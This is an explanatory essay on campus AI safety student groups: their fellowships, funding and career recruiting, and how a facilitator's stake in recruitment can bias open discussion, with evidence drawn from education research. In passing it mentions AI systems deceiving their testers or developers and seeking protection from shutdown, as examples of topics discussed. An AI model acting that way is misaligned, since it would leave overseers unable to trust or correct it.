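# Campus AI Safety Organizers as Discussion Leaders and as Career Recruiters

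## What campus organizers do and where their two roles meet

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what researchers, companies and governments can do to prevent it. Campus AI safety groups are student societies on the subject. Members read papers, hear speakers and debate questions such as whether people could lose control of very capable AI systems, how a company would notice that its system had learned to deceive its testers, and what governments should require. The student organizers book rooms, choose readings and often lead the discussions. Many also hope that some members will end up working in the field, and put a good deal of effort into making that happen.

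Campus AI safety groups are young. Many began inside student societies for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money, and later became more independent. In 2024, organizers of 13 groups who pooled their experience put the number of AI safety groups at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. A worldwide count for 2026 is hard to find. The closest available is a US count by Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, which found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports groups, had 65 organizers from 51 universities in 11 countries in its autumn 2025 programme, and reported over 100 organizers a semester in 2026. A group can operate without Kairos, and one campus can send several organizers, so these figures give only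 a rough idea of the total number of groups.

Campus groups vary a lot in size. In its retrospective on the 2025–26 academic year, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported 50 to 100 active members and a median of about 45 people in the room at its spring talks. Harvard's group had a little over 15 active members three months after it started in 2022.

### The introductory fellowship

Newcomers usually join through an introductory fellowship, which is a small-group course of about six to eight weekly sessions, typically without academic credit. *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*, a Yale Daily News article from autumn 2025, describes a safety fellowship that ran for eight weeks and accepted 25 students from a much larger pool of applicants.

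Many groups work from a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the researcher Richard Ngo first drew up in 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) BlueDot, a training organisation, has since offered one version on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and another on governance. When university groups ran the course in 2022, four to six participants met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home. They started with how machine learning works and why some researchers think AGI could threaten human survival. They then discussed technical proposals, such as training a system on human judgements of its behaviour, or supervising a system whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. The syllabus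 also covered careers in AI safety, so the same facilitator led the discussions of both the research and the jobs.

Assigning the reading as homework has worked poorly. At Georgia Tech, many fellows stopped doing the readings or stopped coming, while others were extremely engaged. In a 2024 vote, organizers favored having participants read during the session by nine to two. A typical evening in this format begins with food and printed copies, and everyone reads in silence before the facilitator opens the discussion. Harvard's founders gave about half of a two-hour Monday meeting to silent reading and found that discussion improved because everybody had read the text. Georgia Tech is considering the same change, with longer sessions to make room for the reading.

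Groups also lose members during the course. Georgia Tech's technical cohorts finished at about half their starting size and its policy cohorts at about 85 per cent. The organizers think discussion works best with five or six people, so they advise starting a technical cohort with ten to twelve. If a group is lively and convinced at the end of a fellowship, that may be as much because of who left as because of the discussions.

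Facilitators need no teaching qualification. Many are organizers, and others took the course earlier or are graduate students the organizers want to involve. They work from a facilitator guide, and the usual advice in 2022 was that anyone who knew the readings would find the job fairly straightforward. That may be true of covering the material, but chairing a disagreement about human extinction among peers, some of them friends, is harder. Contact also continues outside the classroom. Georgia Tech, for example, plans to have the organizer take each cohort to a coffee shop for unstructured conversation between the second and third sessions.

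### What groups promise, and who pays

Groups are fairly open about wanting both to teach and to place people in jobs. In the statement of purpose on its 2026 website, the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia offers learning programmes, research opportunities and "clear pathways connecting members with mentors and careers" in alignment and AI policy. The group also tells visitors that managing the risks of advanced AI is among the most important issues of our time and that the field needs more people. Students who apply for its introductory fellowship can therefore learn the group's position before they discuss it in the first session.

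The founders of Harvard's group put careers first. They described its aim as encouraging undergraduates to go into technical AI safety, and drew its activities as a funnel that ended in more safety researchers. On Monday nights, though, members read and discussed research papers. The founders kept general discussion of existential risk light, partly because they wanted people to find the research interesting for its own sake. They also invited only students who were already considering a career in alignment. Such a group puts much less strain on a facilitator than an introductory course open to sceptics.

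The emphasis can shift with the audience. In April 2026, Georgia Tech's news page introduced the university's student group through its guest talks, fellowships built on reading and discussion, and independent projects. The organizers' retrospective, written for their counterparts at other universities, describes the fellowships as "how we find talented, dedicated members". These descriptions can both be accurate, but a first-year student deciding whether to sign up would learn from the second that the organizers also use the fellowships to find members.

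Funding for the groups has a similar double purpose. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded most university AI safety groups until 2025, when it handed that work to Kairos. Open Philanthropy says in *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*, its notice of an $886,285 grant, that the aim is to improve "the talent pipeline for the field of AI safety". Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, a semester-long programme that, according to its website, is meant to help organizers prepare "themselves and their group members for careers in the field".

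Kairos announced in July 2025 that each group would get $500 initially, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organizer draws up with a mentor. The money covers expenses such as meals, rooms and speakers, and groups without a legal entity spend it through a capped payment card. Kairos mentions personal stipends only for selected graduate students, so most undergraduate organizers in the scheme do not earn a wage. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, a recruitment notice for mentors, sets the commitment at three weekly hour-long calls, followed by a call every month or two. Mentors have typically organized a group themselves for at least a year. Pathfinder also runs workshops, including one on facilitating courses in person.

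Funding has since grown. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years across all its programmes, including support for student groups. Kairos also pays for a new effort to find founders at universities without a group. Chin and Rodskog, who lead that effort, hold a short call with each candidate to judge mission alignment, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. Screening for mission alignment makes sense if the job is to build a lasting group, but it also means that a new organizer will probably hold a firm view on the main question before leading any discussion of it.

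### What recruiting consists of

Recruitment here means any effort to move a participant towards AI safety work. The mildest kind is posting opportunities that participants can freely ignore. Groups keep a Slack or Discord channel for openings, and some send a monthly newsletter with events and positions.

Student groups have had mixed results with their own research projects, so many refer members to outside programmes that pair newcomers with experienced researchers, which require a little more of participants. These include SPAR, a part-time, remote programme that Kairos runs, and MATS, which is harder to get into. Organizers at Georgia Tech gave fellowship graduates project ideas and mentored them in-house, but expected only two of six projects to produce anything publishable. They also encouraged people to choose SPAR mentors, propose follow-up ideas and try one- or two-week research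 sprints, but no fellow continued independently afterwards.

Organizers think personal follow-up is what changes careers. The Georgia Tech group calls one-to-one conversations "probably your most underused tool", and its leaders hold about four a week with new people. They reason that blog posts and talks aren't enough to move someone off a default career path, because each person has a different picture of the world and different doubts about AI. One of their success stories began with a dinner. The guest joined the organizing team within about a week, later completed a competitive fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. These conversations can be very good for the student, but they are private, and the organizer may also lead the student's discussion group.

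Organizers also recruit through selection. In autumn 2025 Georgia Tech's group accepted about 58 of 150 applicants to its technical fellowship and 22 of 94 to its policy fellowship. In spring, when fewer people applied, it accepted more than three-quarters of applicants to each. During the course, the organizers look for participants with high potential, then recommend them for projects, send them to workshops and tell them that they would make good organizers. Trips to Washington and to a research conference in Berkeley were for organizers and members of this kind. The criteria include reliability, achievement in the person's own field, awareness of uncertainty and readiness to revise a view in light of new evidence, but not agreement with the group. A thoughtful sceptic could meet these criteria, but the group published no figures on whether sceptics are invited.

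Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database through which organizations can share what they know about programme participants and job applicants. Kairos describes it as "consent-first", meaning that candidates can see everything on their profiles, add to it, and opt out at any time.

It is hard to say how much this work achieves. Georgia Tech's group reports that more than 15 members have been placed in paid fellowships and full-time jobs since its previous update. Kairos traced around 80 people from all its programmes into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations, using an automated search and then checking each case by hand. It believes its programmes account for a large share of those careers, but concedes that it is harder to establish what would have happened without them. Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups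 as their most common career influence, but there were so few AI safety groups before 2022 that many of those respondents had probably come through effective altruism societies. Georgia Tech's group also reports that almost all of its members who finished a competitive fellowship, or seem likely to stay in the field, showed an interest early on. If that holds elsewhere, recruiters more often find people who take an interest early than persuade those who are doubtful, and they have less to gain from trying to persuade them than they might suppose.

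### Role conflict

Suppose a participant in the third week of a fellowship asks whether people in the field exaggerate AI risk. The facilitator thinks this participant is the sharpest person in the group and hopes she will apply to an AI safety research programme next month.

When a participant asks whether AI risk is exaggerated, the facilitator, as discussion leader, should ask what makes her doubt the risk, present the best case for the doubt and the best reply, let the others disagree, and accept that she may go home thinking the risk is exaggerated. As a recruiter, the same person wants her to still be keen in four weeks, and an evening that strengthens her doubts could lose the programme an applicant. This is a role conflict, in which doing one job well gives a person reason to do another badly. The conflict exists even if the facilitator answers her perfectly, and she can't easily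 tell whether the recruiting role influenced the answer.

Organizers' two roles can conflict because participants in an introductory fellowship are discussing the premise of the career that the organizers recruit for. If the risk is small, much of the case for changing one's plans disappears. Chemistry lecturers also hope that their best students will go on to research, but nobody worries much about it because their courses don't debate whether chemistry is real. There is far less conflict when a fellowship participant has already decided to enter the field and wants to know where to apply. Leading discussions can also interfere with recruiting, since a facilitator anxious to seem fair may withhold a job notice that a student would have been glad to get.

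People who complain about biased facilitators tend to confuse having an opinion, making an argument and having a stake. An opinion is a belief, such as that advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, and someone who holds it can still give the other side a proper hearing. Making an argument means offering reasons, which the listener can examine and reject, and people can argue well for views they do not hold, as debaters do. Having a stake means standing to gain or lose by what the listener does. A recruiter on commission has a stake even if he has no opinion, and a retired professor may have strong opinions without standing to gain from where her students end up.

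AI safety organizers' views about AI risk tend to give them a stake in students' career choices. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe is likely, and that too few people are working to prevent it, has a reason to care what a talented 20-year-old does after graduation, whether or not a grant or a placement record also depends on it. That reason is honourable and may be correct, but it means that a facilitator who keeps quiet about their own views still has a stake in what students choose.

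## How recruiting can distort an open discussion

A facilitator with a stake in what students choose can distort a discussion without saying anything false. In 2023 a critic who shared the aim of getting people into AI safety work warned that this aim gave organizers a reason to worry less about whether their arguments were sound. Most of the evidence comes from first-person accounts and reasoning about incentives, so it shows more about how the distortion works than about how common it is.

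### Arguments that point one way

In the critic's first example, an organizer tells newcomers what percentage of surveyed AI researchers see a certain chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent), but leaves out that experts differ widely. The figure may be accurate, but newcomers will probably take it for something close to a consensus. One reader replied that the omission matters less than it seems, because a tenth of researchers thinking extinction possible is a huge number for such an extreme claim, even if the other nine-tenths don't. That is a reasonable argument for taking precautions when experts disagree, but participants can only follow it if they know about the disagreement.

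The critic also worried about arguments with premises that nobody in the room has checked. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Some organizers present this as inevitable without saying that they are assuming an AI trained with rewards will end up trying to maximise reward. Researchers disagree about that assumption. A facilitator has to know that the argument relies on it, but doesn't have to settle whether it is true.

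Many organizers are badly placed to notice such gaps. They often do no technical research, and took up outreach because they already thought the problem important. They also quickly learn which arguments appeal to first-year students, and those may not be the sound ones. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had complained that very few people could give him an argument for working on existential risk from AI that he didn't think obviously flawed. The critic expected weak arguments to hurt recruitment too, since people in machine learning would raise objections that organizers hadn't anticipated, and recruits with mistaken beliefs about the problem would work on useless solutions.

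People who want better arguments disagree about which ones are better. The critic preferred a recent overview of catastrophic AI risks to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* because it dealt with systems more like current ones. One commenter thought the book was obviously more rigorous, and another pointed out that a contemporary argument isn't necessarily correct. So a dated reading list is weak evidence that a group argues one-sidedly. The evidence is stronger if the facilitator has a practised reply to every common objection and can't name one that still seems unanswered.

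### How much a selection of true arguments proves

Filtered evidence, chosen by someone who wants a particular conclusion, proves less than the same evidence found at random. To see how much less, suppose a participant initially gives a claim about AI risk a 20% chance of being true. Ten considerations bear on the claim, and each has a 60% chance of favouring it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The facilitator knows all ten and presents three, all favourable.

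If the participant assumes those three are a random sample, each one multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.84, which is a probability of 0.84/1.84, or about 46%.

Now suppose she knows that the facilitator searched all ten considerations for three that favoured the claim. She has learned only that at least three of the ten do. If the claim is true, the chances of there being none, one or two favourable considerations are 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.0106, so the chance of at least three is about 98.8%. If the claim is false, those chances are 0.0060, 0.0403 and 0.1209, so the chance of at least three is about 83.3%. Her odds rise by a factor of only 0.988/0.833, or 1.19, to about 0.30, which is a probability of about 23%. The facilitator would find three favourable considerations about five times out of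 six even if the claim were false, so finding them is only weak evidence that it is true.

| What the participant learns | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable considerations, taken as a random sample | 3.38 | 46% |
| Three favourable considerations, picked from ten | 1.19 | 23% |
| All ten considerations: six for, four against | 2.25 | 36% |
| All ten considerations: three for, seven against | 0.20 | 5% |

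The arithmetic assumes that the ten considerations are equally strong and, conditional on whether the claim is true, independent of one another. It also assumes that the facilitator always presents three favourable ones if at least three exist, and that the participant knows this and knows that there were ten in total. In real discussions, arguments for AI risk often share a premise, in which case three of them are weaker evidence than three independent ones, even for someone who hears a fair sample. Nobody can say how many considerations there are, so a listener who suspects filtering has to guess how much to discount what they hear.

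Filtering also hurts facilitators with a good case once participants realise the considerations have been selected. If the claim is true, the most likely split is six considerations in favour and four against. A participant who hears all ten gives the claim a 36% probability, compared with 23% if she hears only a selection and discounts it.

Organizers can distort a discussion without intending to. Those who learned about AI risk from a one-sided syllabus can mislead people even by passing on a fair sample of everything they know. Any six-week course has to leave most things out, but this doesn't create the same bias if organizers choose the most important considerations, whichever side they support.

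### Agreement without reasons

Even with a balanced reading list, participants may defer to the texts or the facilitator. The critic noticed that people in reading groups can come to feel they are supposed to find the arguments for AI risk correct, and then hesitate to disagree. Some participants skim the reading and accept its conclusion without learning the argument, and others accept the conclusion even though they notice they are confused.

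Deference, or adopting a view because a trusted person holds it, is often sensible. A philosophy student can't check most claims about how neural networks learn and has to rely on somebody. But if six participants all take their view from the facilitator, seven people appear to have thought about the question and agreed, when only the facilitator has thought about it. The participants may then count each other's agreement as further evidence.

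Recruiting can distort a discussion because a recruiter has little reason to challenge someone who already agrees. A participant who says the risk seems exaggerated may get twenty minutes of questions and counterarguments. If she says she finds the reading convincing, the facilitator is pleased and moves on, though her reasons may be no better. This becomes a problem when the course turns to careers and a student starts making plans based on a conclusion she can't defend.

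### Reasons to think the worry is overrated

The same critic listed several reasons why this might matter less than it seems, including that people may be able to do useful work without having worked out for themselves why AI is dangerous or which research is promising. That is plausible for someone who runs an office or maintains software, but less so for a researcher choosing a problem. It also concerns what the field gains, so it doesn't help a student decide whether the career is right for her.

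Another reason was that careful examination might leave people too confused to do anything useful. This will sometimes happen, and it is a real loss if the risk is serious. But a student who is still confused after hearing both sides may be right to hold off changing her degree. The critic also acknowledged that organizers might have better uses for their time, and that the groups might already reason well enough. Concern about AI became more mainstream between the first draft in December 2022 and publication, so organizers had less need for strange arguments.

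The last reason was that alignment researchers disagree about a great deal, so it can be hard to tell whether someone reasons badly or just starts from different assumptions. Organizers should remember this before accusing one another of poor reasoning. It is also a good reason to let newcomers see the researchers' disagreements. The critic preferred to stop having conversations aimed at persuasion and to help people who were already motivated to apply for things.

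### Narrative syncing

In some conversations, people are working out what the group believes while appearing to discuss what is true. In *Narrative Syncing*, Anna Salamon (2022) uses the title phrase for statements whose main purpose is to get people to think or talk about something in the same way. Examples include "The sand is lava", said by a child explaining the rules of a game, and "We don't shout around here", if the speaker means it as a rule. By contrast, "It will probably rain tomorrow" is ordinary information, because saying it doesn't affect the weather.

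Her main example came from workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Participants would ask her which careers they should go into to help, and she merged several of them into a character called Alec. In one version, she tells Alec truthfully that she isn't sure, mentions a few places that are hiring, and recommends that he develop his own picture of the problem. Alec is annoyed and wonders why he signed up. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning and apply to AI safety organizations. Alec accepts this, but she feels vaguely dirty afterwards.

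Salamon came to think that Alec had really been asking which careers would make the community treat him as a committed member, and that her second answer had told him. She would now say that the group tries not to have an approved answer and encourages people to form their own views. She would gladly share hers, adding that she might change them and that others in the field may disagree. This would still be narrative syncing, because it proposes a norm, but Alec could recognize it as one.

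She saw no harm in setting norms openly. But when people mistake a norm-setting statement for information, they change their beliefs more than they would if they understood its purpose. Others in the room also become less willing to say what they think, because disagreeing with the statement now means breaking a norm.

Salamon later suggested spotting it by checking whether people feel pressure not to disagree, and whether that pressure comes from a wish not to disrupt the group's coordination. An employee meets a lot of this pressure when telling colleagues that their start-up will probably fail, and less when calling the company logo ugly. It also arises when a newcomer joins a long discussion and rejects an assumption that everyone else is relying on. The others may "explain" the assumption in a way that encourages him to give in. Salamon suggested that they instead ask him openly to accept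 it for the sake of argument, so that they can finish. Fellowship facilitators will often need to make that request, because a session on technical proposals assumes there is a problem to solve.

One commenter accepted the concept but thought it didn't fit the AI safety example. In the commenter's view, Alec was annoyed because he came for help and got advice he could have found in a blog post, and no theory about membership is needed to explain that. The commenter thought the third answer works better because it offers him company and help with funding. The commenter added that advice on getting better at something usually also helps a person fit in with others who do it. Someone who asks the members of a Go club how to improve will get much the same answer whether he cares about the game or about being liked.

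The objection seems right about Alec, and Salamon agreed that he wasn't persuasive on his own. She replied that go club members win and lose fair games all the time, so they soon find out whether advice works, and they don't need to coordinate to play. A student choosing a research area in AI safety may wait years for a comparable result. Bad advice can persist for a long time under those conditions if following it also marks a person as a member.

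Another commenter guessed that the more power people think someone has, the more of that person's remarks they hear as instructions. If so, an organizer who also recruits has to speak more carefully than an ordinary member. A remark like "Most of us end up working on evaluations" (tests of what AI systems can do) is small talk from a fellow student, but it may sound like an entry requirement from someone who decides whom to recommend for projects.

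### Doubts that the group never hears

Participants can also appear to agree while keeping their doubts, as a Finnish data scientist described in a long account in 2022. She had a master's degree and about five years' experience in data science and machine learning, and she helped run the effective altruism group in Finland. Many people around her thought AI risk was hugely important, but she couldn't see why. She read *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, then joined a cohort of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that many campus groups use.

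The course seemed to go well. She said little at first but more in later meetings, and her friends started encouraging her to write her thoughts down. After each meeting, though, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She eventually realised that she had been attending as "me but AI safety compatible", a person who used the right slang, referred to a lot of reading, was relaxed about what future systems might do, and talked about what "we" should work on. New arguments changed this persona's views but not her own intuitions, because she never brought those into the conversation.

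Recruitment doesn't explain much of this. She was already a volunteer in the movement, and nothing in her account suggests that her facilitator had a position to fill. She was afraid her friends would think less of her. When she asked, they told her she could stay undecided about AI risk and remain their friend as long as she didn't actively work against AI safety, and she concluded that most of the pressure came from her own expectations. She also saw that being convinced would suit her, since the field had money, people she admired and a use for her skills. If she decided the movement was wrong about something this important, she might have to leave it. Participants can evidently hide doubts with no recruiter present, and a recruiter who might help their careers gives them another reason to.

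When people hide their doubts, the group loses criticism it could have used. One of her complaints was that the syllabus described an AI agent as deceiving its developers, when in her view human evaluators had merely judged its behaviour badly. After she published her account, Richard Ngo, who designed the course, thanked her for pointing out the ambiguity and rewrote the passage more carefully.

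Her friends had meanwhile been deferring to her. One told her that he now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it important, though she thought of her own comments as hesitant rambling. Doubts can spread by deference just as beliefs can, so shared scepticism in a group doesn't show that its members thought independently either.

This kind of concealment is hard to notice. An observer at one of the data scientist's later meetings would have seen a fluent and engaged participant. Perhaps the best clue is that a participant always sounds like the readings and never brings in anything from her own work, particularly if she does machine learning for a living, as the data scientist does.

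### Pay and targets

Organizers may hide doubts too. A Columbia organizer's resignation post made related complaints about effective altruism groups. In 2023, someone who had helped restart a club at another university responded with a nearly identical experience, having left because the others wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. To this person, members who put AI safety first seemed to get more recognition from senior people, better connections and easier access to money. The former organizer felt sure that claiming the same priority would secure a grant, but refused to lie. Nobody tested that belief, and it comes from someone who left unhappy. Still, an organizer who believes the same thing and needs the grant has a reason to keep quiet about any doubts.

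Another commenter described a slower process that involves no lying. Students who are paid to promote AI safety may feel uncomfortable if they only half believe in it, and can relieve the discomfort by believing in it more, without noticing the change. The commenter suspected that the effect grows with the amount they're paid, and would rather pay organizers too little than too much.

Most undergraduates in Kairos' scheme earn no wage, so this matters less for them. But they may hope for jobs in the field, which would give them a reason to impress the people who fund and mentor them.

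Targets probably matter more. Kairos and Georgia Tech's group both count the people they help enter the field, and funders want to know those numbers. But a participant who studies the case for AI risk, rejects it for good reasons and becomes a doctor adds nothing to either count, however good the discussions were. An organizer who has four free hours and a funder who counts placements will be inclined to spend those hours on the participant who is about to apply. The pressure on any one group may be mild, since Kairos funds groups based on a budget rather than per recruit.

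Career counts can also lead organizers to overestimate the effect of persuasion. The Finnish data scientist asked the convinced people around her what they had read beforehand. The most common answer was roughly that they had always found the subject important and had started reading for that reason. Her sample was small, but the finding fits Georgia Tech's observation that almost all the members who went furthest showed an interest early on. An organizer who credits such careers to good arguments may conclude that pushing harder would produce more such careers. It is a bad sign if a group knows how many members got into fellowships but has no idea how many changed their minds, in either direction.

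### When the facilitator is also choosing people

Participants have a more immediate reason to hide doubts if the discussion leader may later select or recommend them. The workshops where Salamon met her Alecs are a useful precedent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, ran them with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. Each workshop lasted four days and brought together about 15 people. According to MIRI's web page for the series, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the goal was to provide a place for discussion and introduce some thinking tools. As of 2023, MIRI wasn't actively planning more workshops.

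The workshops also helped MIRI hire, as Salamon confirmed in a reply to *AIRCS Workshop*, an account by Arthur, a French computer scientist. He had applied to MIRI in 2019, and MIRI wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding. For one exercise, participants had to work on a personal problem. One of Arthur's biggest problems was that he needed a salary, and the staff member helping him might have a say in whether MIRI hired him.

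Buck Shlegeris, who was also Arthur's recruiter, gave a talk on AI timelines. He compared the computing power of brains with that of machines, argued that supercomputers would soon be able to simulate the whole evolution of life, and asked the audience what was wrong with this. Arthur raised only a minor objection, that the environment would have to be simulated too. He also thought that science and technology don't work like that, because nothing works by default and somebody has to have a precise plan. He kept this to himself, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because it "probably would not have helped my recruitment either". Shlegeris often asked for objections and seems to have wanted them, but Arthur shared this one only in a blog post, after MIRI had turned him down.

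Arthur also held back questions. He had hoped to learn what MIRI wanted developers for, but he never asked, partly because the question came to seem in bad taste. He thought he would enjoy the workshop more if he knew he had no chance of the job, but he didn't ask because asking might lower his chances.

He did voice his doubts, though. At his first interview he told MIRI that he wasn't convinced its work was important, and that an organization which raises money by convincing people of its importance has an incentive to be persuasive whether or not its beliefs are true. He expected this to end his application, but MIRI invited him to continue. At the workshop he kept asking why anyone should put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or more. A staff member told him that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks, and he concluded that his scepticism was why he didn't get the internship.

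Shlegeris, replying to *AIRCS Workshop*, gave a different reason. He had guessed before the workshop that Arthur had too little background in AI safety to fit in right away, and the workshop confirmed this. He also thought Arthur had misinterpreted several things people said. Both men may be sincere. Participants hide what they guess the assessor doesn't want to hear, so even an assessor who welcomes doubt can hear less of it.

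Reassurance didn't help much. Someone from MIRI told Arthur to treat the workshop as a chance to meet people and not as an interview. Half a week after it ended, he learned that MIRI wouldn't take his application further, and Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had been the deciding factor. Shlegeris also said he was unusually open with applicants, but admitted that this often wasn't enough to make everything okay.

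Arthur warned readers that the rejection had probably biased his account, and another commenter who knew such events thought they troubled him more than they would most people. Fellowship participants also usually aren't waiting for a job offer, so they should feel less pressure, but it lasts for weeks, and they may not know when the organizers are judging them or for what. Georgia Tech's organizers look for promising people throughout the course, partly by watching for readiness to change one's mind, so a student who hides a doubt may be hiding something that would have impressed them. Telling participants about that criterion would help, although some would then pretend to change their minds.

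## Choosing between neutrality, declared opinion and advocacy

A facilitator who wants a fair discussion can keep their own opinion private, state it while protecting people who disagree, or argue for it. Schoolteachers face the same choice when they teach politics or religion, and researchers have studied it far more in schools than in student societies. The findings apply only partly to fellowships, because pupils are younger than fellowship participants, must attend, and are graded.

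### Four positions on the teacher's role

*Discussing Controversial Issues* (Kelly, 1986) describes four positions a teacher can take, which differ in whether the teacher raises contested questions, gives opposing views a fair hearing, and says what they think. Kelly argues for the position called committed impartiality.

| Position | Contested questions | Opposing views | Teacher's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
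| Exclusive neutrality | Off the agenda | Never come up | Private |
| Exclusive partiality | On the agenda | Missing or dismissed | The only one with support from the teacher |
| Neutral impartiality | On the agenda | Get a fair hearing | Private |
| Committed impartiality | On the agenda | Get a fair hearing | Stated, with reasons |

A campus group that practiced exclusive neutrality would explain how AI systems work but never ask whether they are dangerous, which would leave it little reason to exist. A group that practiced exclusive partiality would assign only one side's readings and treat objections as mistakes to correct. Few organizers would choose this on purpose, but someone who has read only one side can do it unintentionally.

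Most organizers are choosing between neutral impartiality and committed impartiality. An article from the EdCan Network, a Canadian education organisation, explains why Kelly distinguished neutrality from impartiality. Neutrality concerns the teacher's personal stance, while impartiality concerns how they run the lesson. A teacher can steer pupils through framing, emphasis and the choice of readings without ever stating a view, or can state a view and still run a balanced discussion. So never giving an opinion doesn't prove that an organizer ran a fair session.

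Teachers have been harder to convince than theorists. *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, a 2006 paper, reports interviews with twelve secondary teachers in one rural US county. The teachers generally rejected Kelly's call for them to disclose their positions.

### The neutral chair

From 1967 Lawrence Stenhouse led the Humanities Curriculum Project, a British programme based on neutral impartiality in which adolescents discussed subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes. It cost about £250,000, and 36 schools took part in the trials. MacDonald, who had worked on the project's evaluation, summarised it in *Safari Profiles* (1975). The team asked how a teacher in a democracy should handle controversial questions of value, and concluded that the teacher should chair the discussion, accept a duty not to promote their own view, and protect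 disagreement instead of working towards consensus.

A neutral chair listens, summarises, controls interruptions, brings in new evidence, tolerates silence and steps in when the group agrees too early. The chair is also responsible for the quality of the discussion, and so should challenge a pupil's poor argument even if that might look like taking sides. Pupils talk to the group rather than to the teacher. Critics complained that the materials were too difficult to discuss before pupils had understood them, and supporters replied, "You discuss because you do not understand". Participants in an AI safety fellowship are in much the same position, because they often only partly understand a technical paper.

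MacDonald reported that schools found the method hard to absorb, and that individual reactions ranged "from dismal failure to spectacular success". The testing programme was seriously flawed, but it suggested that pupils gained in language skills and self-esteem if their teachers had been trained. This matters for campus groups because their facilitators may have had very little training.

The project also tried materials on race in six schools, partly to test a claim that teaching about race increases prejudice, which the results didn't support. According to Bagley, specially trained teachers using the neutral-chair approach got moderate but statistically significant shifts towards tolerant attitudes. People can evidently change their minds in a discussion whose leader never argues for anything, which should reassure an organizer who thinks neutrality means giving up all influence. But somebody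 had chosen the materials the pupils discussed. In a fellowship, the readings come largely from people who think AI risk is serious, so a silent facilitator leaves the persuading to those writers.

*The Neutral Teacher* (1975), by the philosopher Mary Warnock, is one of the best-known replies to this approach. Warnock objected that pupils have to learn how people draw conclusions from evidence, and can hardly learn it from a teacher who never draws any. A fellowship participant might hear six weeks of arguments on both sides about AI risk without once watching an informed person weigh them up, and could leave thinking that the question is a matter of taste.

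Warnock's objection to neutrality is strongest if the teacher knows how to reach a sound conclusion. An undergraduate facilitator may have accepted AI risk on the word of people they admire, in which case declaring their opinion would only show students how to defer to others. Warnock later wrote that a teacher's first duty is to teach what is known, and that nobody can consistently do so while adding "but I may be wrong". That may hold for teaching the date of a battle, but a facilitator who forecasts the effects of machines that don't exist yet has to admit they may be wrong.

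Another problem with neutrality in an AI safety group is that participants can usually guess the facilitator's view from the group's name or website. In Tes' *It's OK to be biased*, a science-education researcher argues that teachers discussing controversial science should be open about their biases instead of pretending to be neutral, and that students should take those biases into account. But a leader's opinion can also discourage discussion. In Persuasion's *Educators Should Practice Principled Neutrality*, a head of school writes that his position gives his voice a weight that can inhibit students from finding their own views. An organizer who also recruits has some of the same influence over participants.

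### What happens when teachers share their views

The best evidence on disclosure comes from American high schools. *The Political Classroom*, by Hess and McAvoy, draws on a study that followed 1,001 students in 35 classes at 21 schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin between 2005 and 2009. The researchers combined observation with questionnaires, which students and teachers filled in before and after the course, and interviews with 226 of the students near the end. They contacted participants again after high school.

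*Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, a summary of the findings, reports that the teachers split evenly on whether sharing their views was appropriate. Those against sharing worried that students would adopt the teacher's view or pretend to, perhaps for a better grade. Those in favour thought that sharing could show students how to reason through a hard question, or that admitting a bias was more respectful than hiding it.

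When the researchers surveyed students after the course, 79% had no objection to a teacher giving an opinion, and about 77% didn't expect to adopt the teacher's view as a result. The researchers found no evidence that classes moved towards their teacher's ideology. Students did object to teachers who "push" or "preach", so most of them saw a difference between hearing a teacher's opinion and being pressured to agree with it.

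Other findings are reasons for teachers not to share their opinions. Most students thought a teacher's opinion wouldn't change their own, but 41% suspected that it would change other students' minds. The 23% who thought they might move towards the teacher's view were more likely to be poorer students and to have low scores on political knowledge. Students whose teachers didn't share their opinions liked having to "think more" for themselves and were significantly more likely to feel responsible for taking part.

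The link with political knowledge should worry AI safety facilitators most. A 17-year-old has usually absorbed some politics from family and friends before a teacher says anything, but someone who joins an introductory fellowship may have no settled view about whether an AI system could deceive its testers, and may know nobody who does. If people who know less are easier to influence, a facilitator's opinion probably counts for more in a fellowship than a teacher's does in a civics class. Hess and McAvoy also note that teachers and students in politically like-minded schools largely agreed from the start. A fellowship that mostly attracts worried students could look just as free of influence, because its members and facilitators would already largely agree.

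These surveys can't show which policy is better, partly because most students liked whatever their own teacher did. In the first follow-up, 297 students agreed with their teacher's policy on sharing, 12 disagreed and 23 weren't sure. An organizer who asks participants at the end whether they minded the facilitator's approach will probably hear that they didn't, whichever approach it was.

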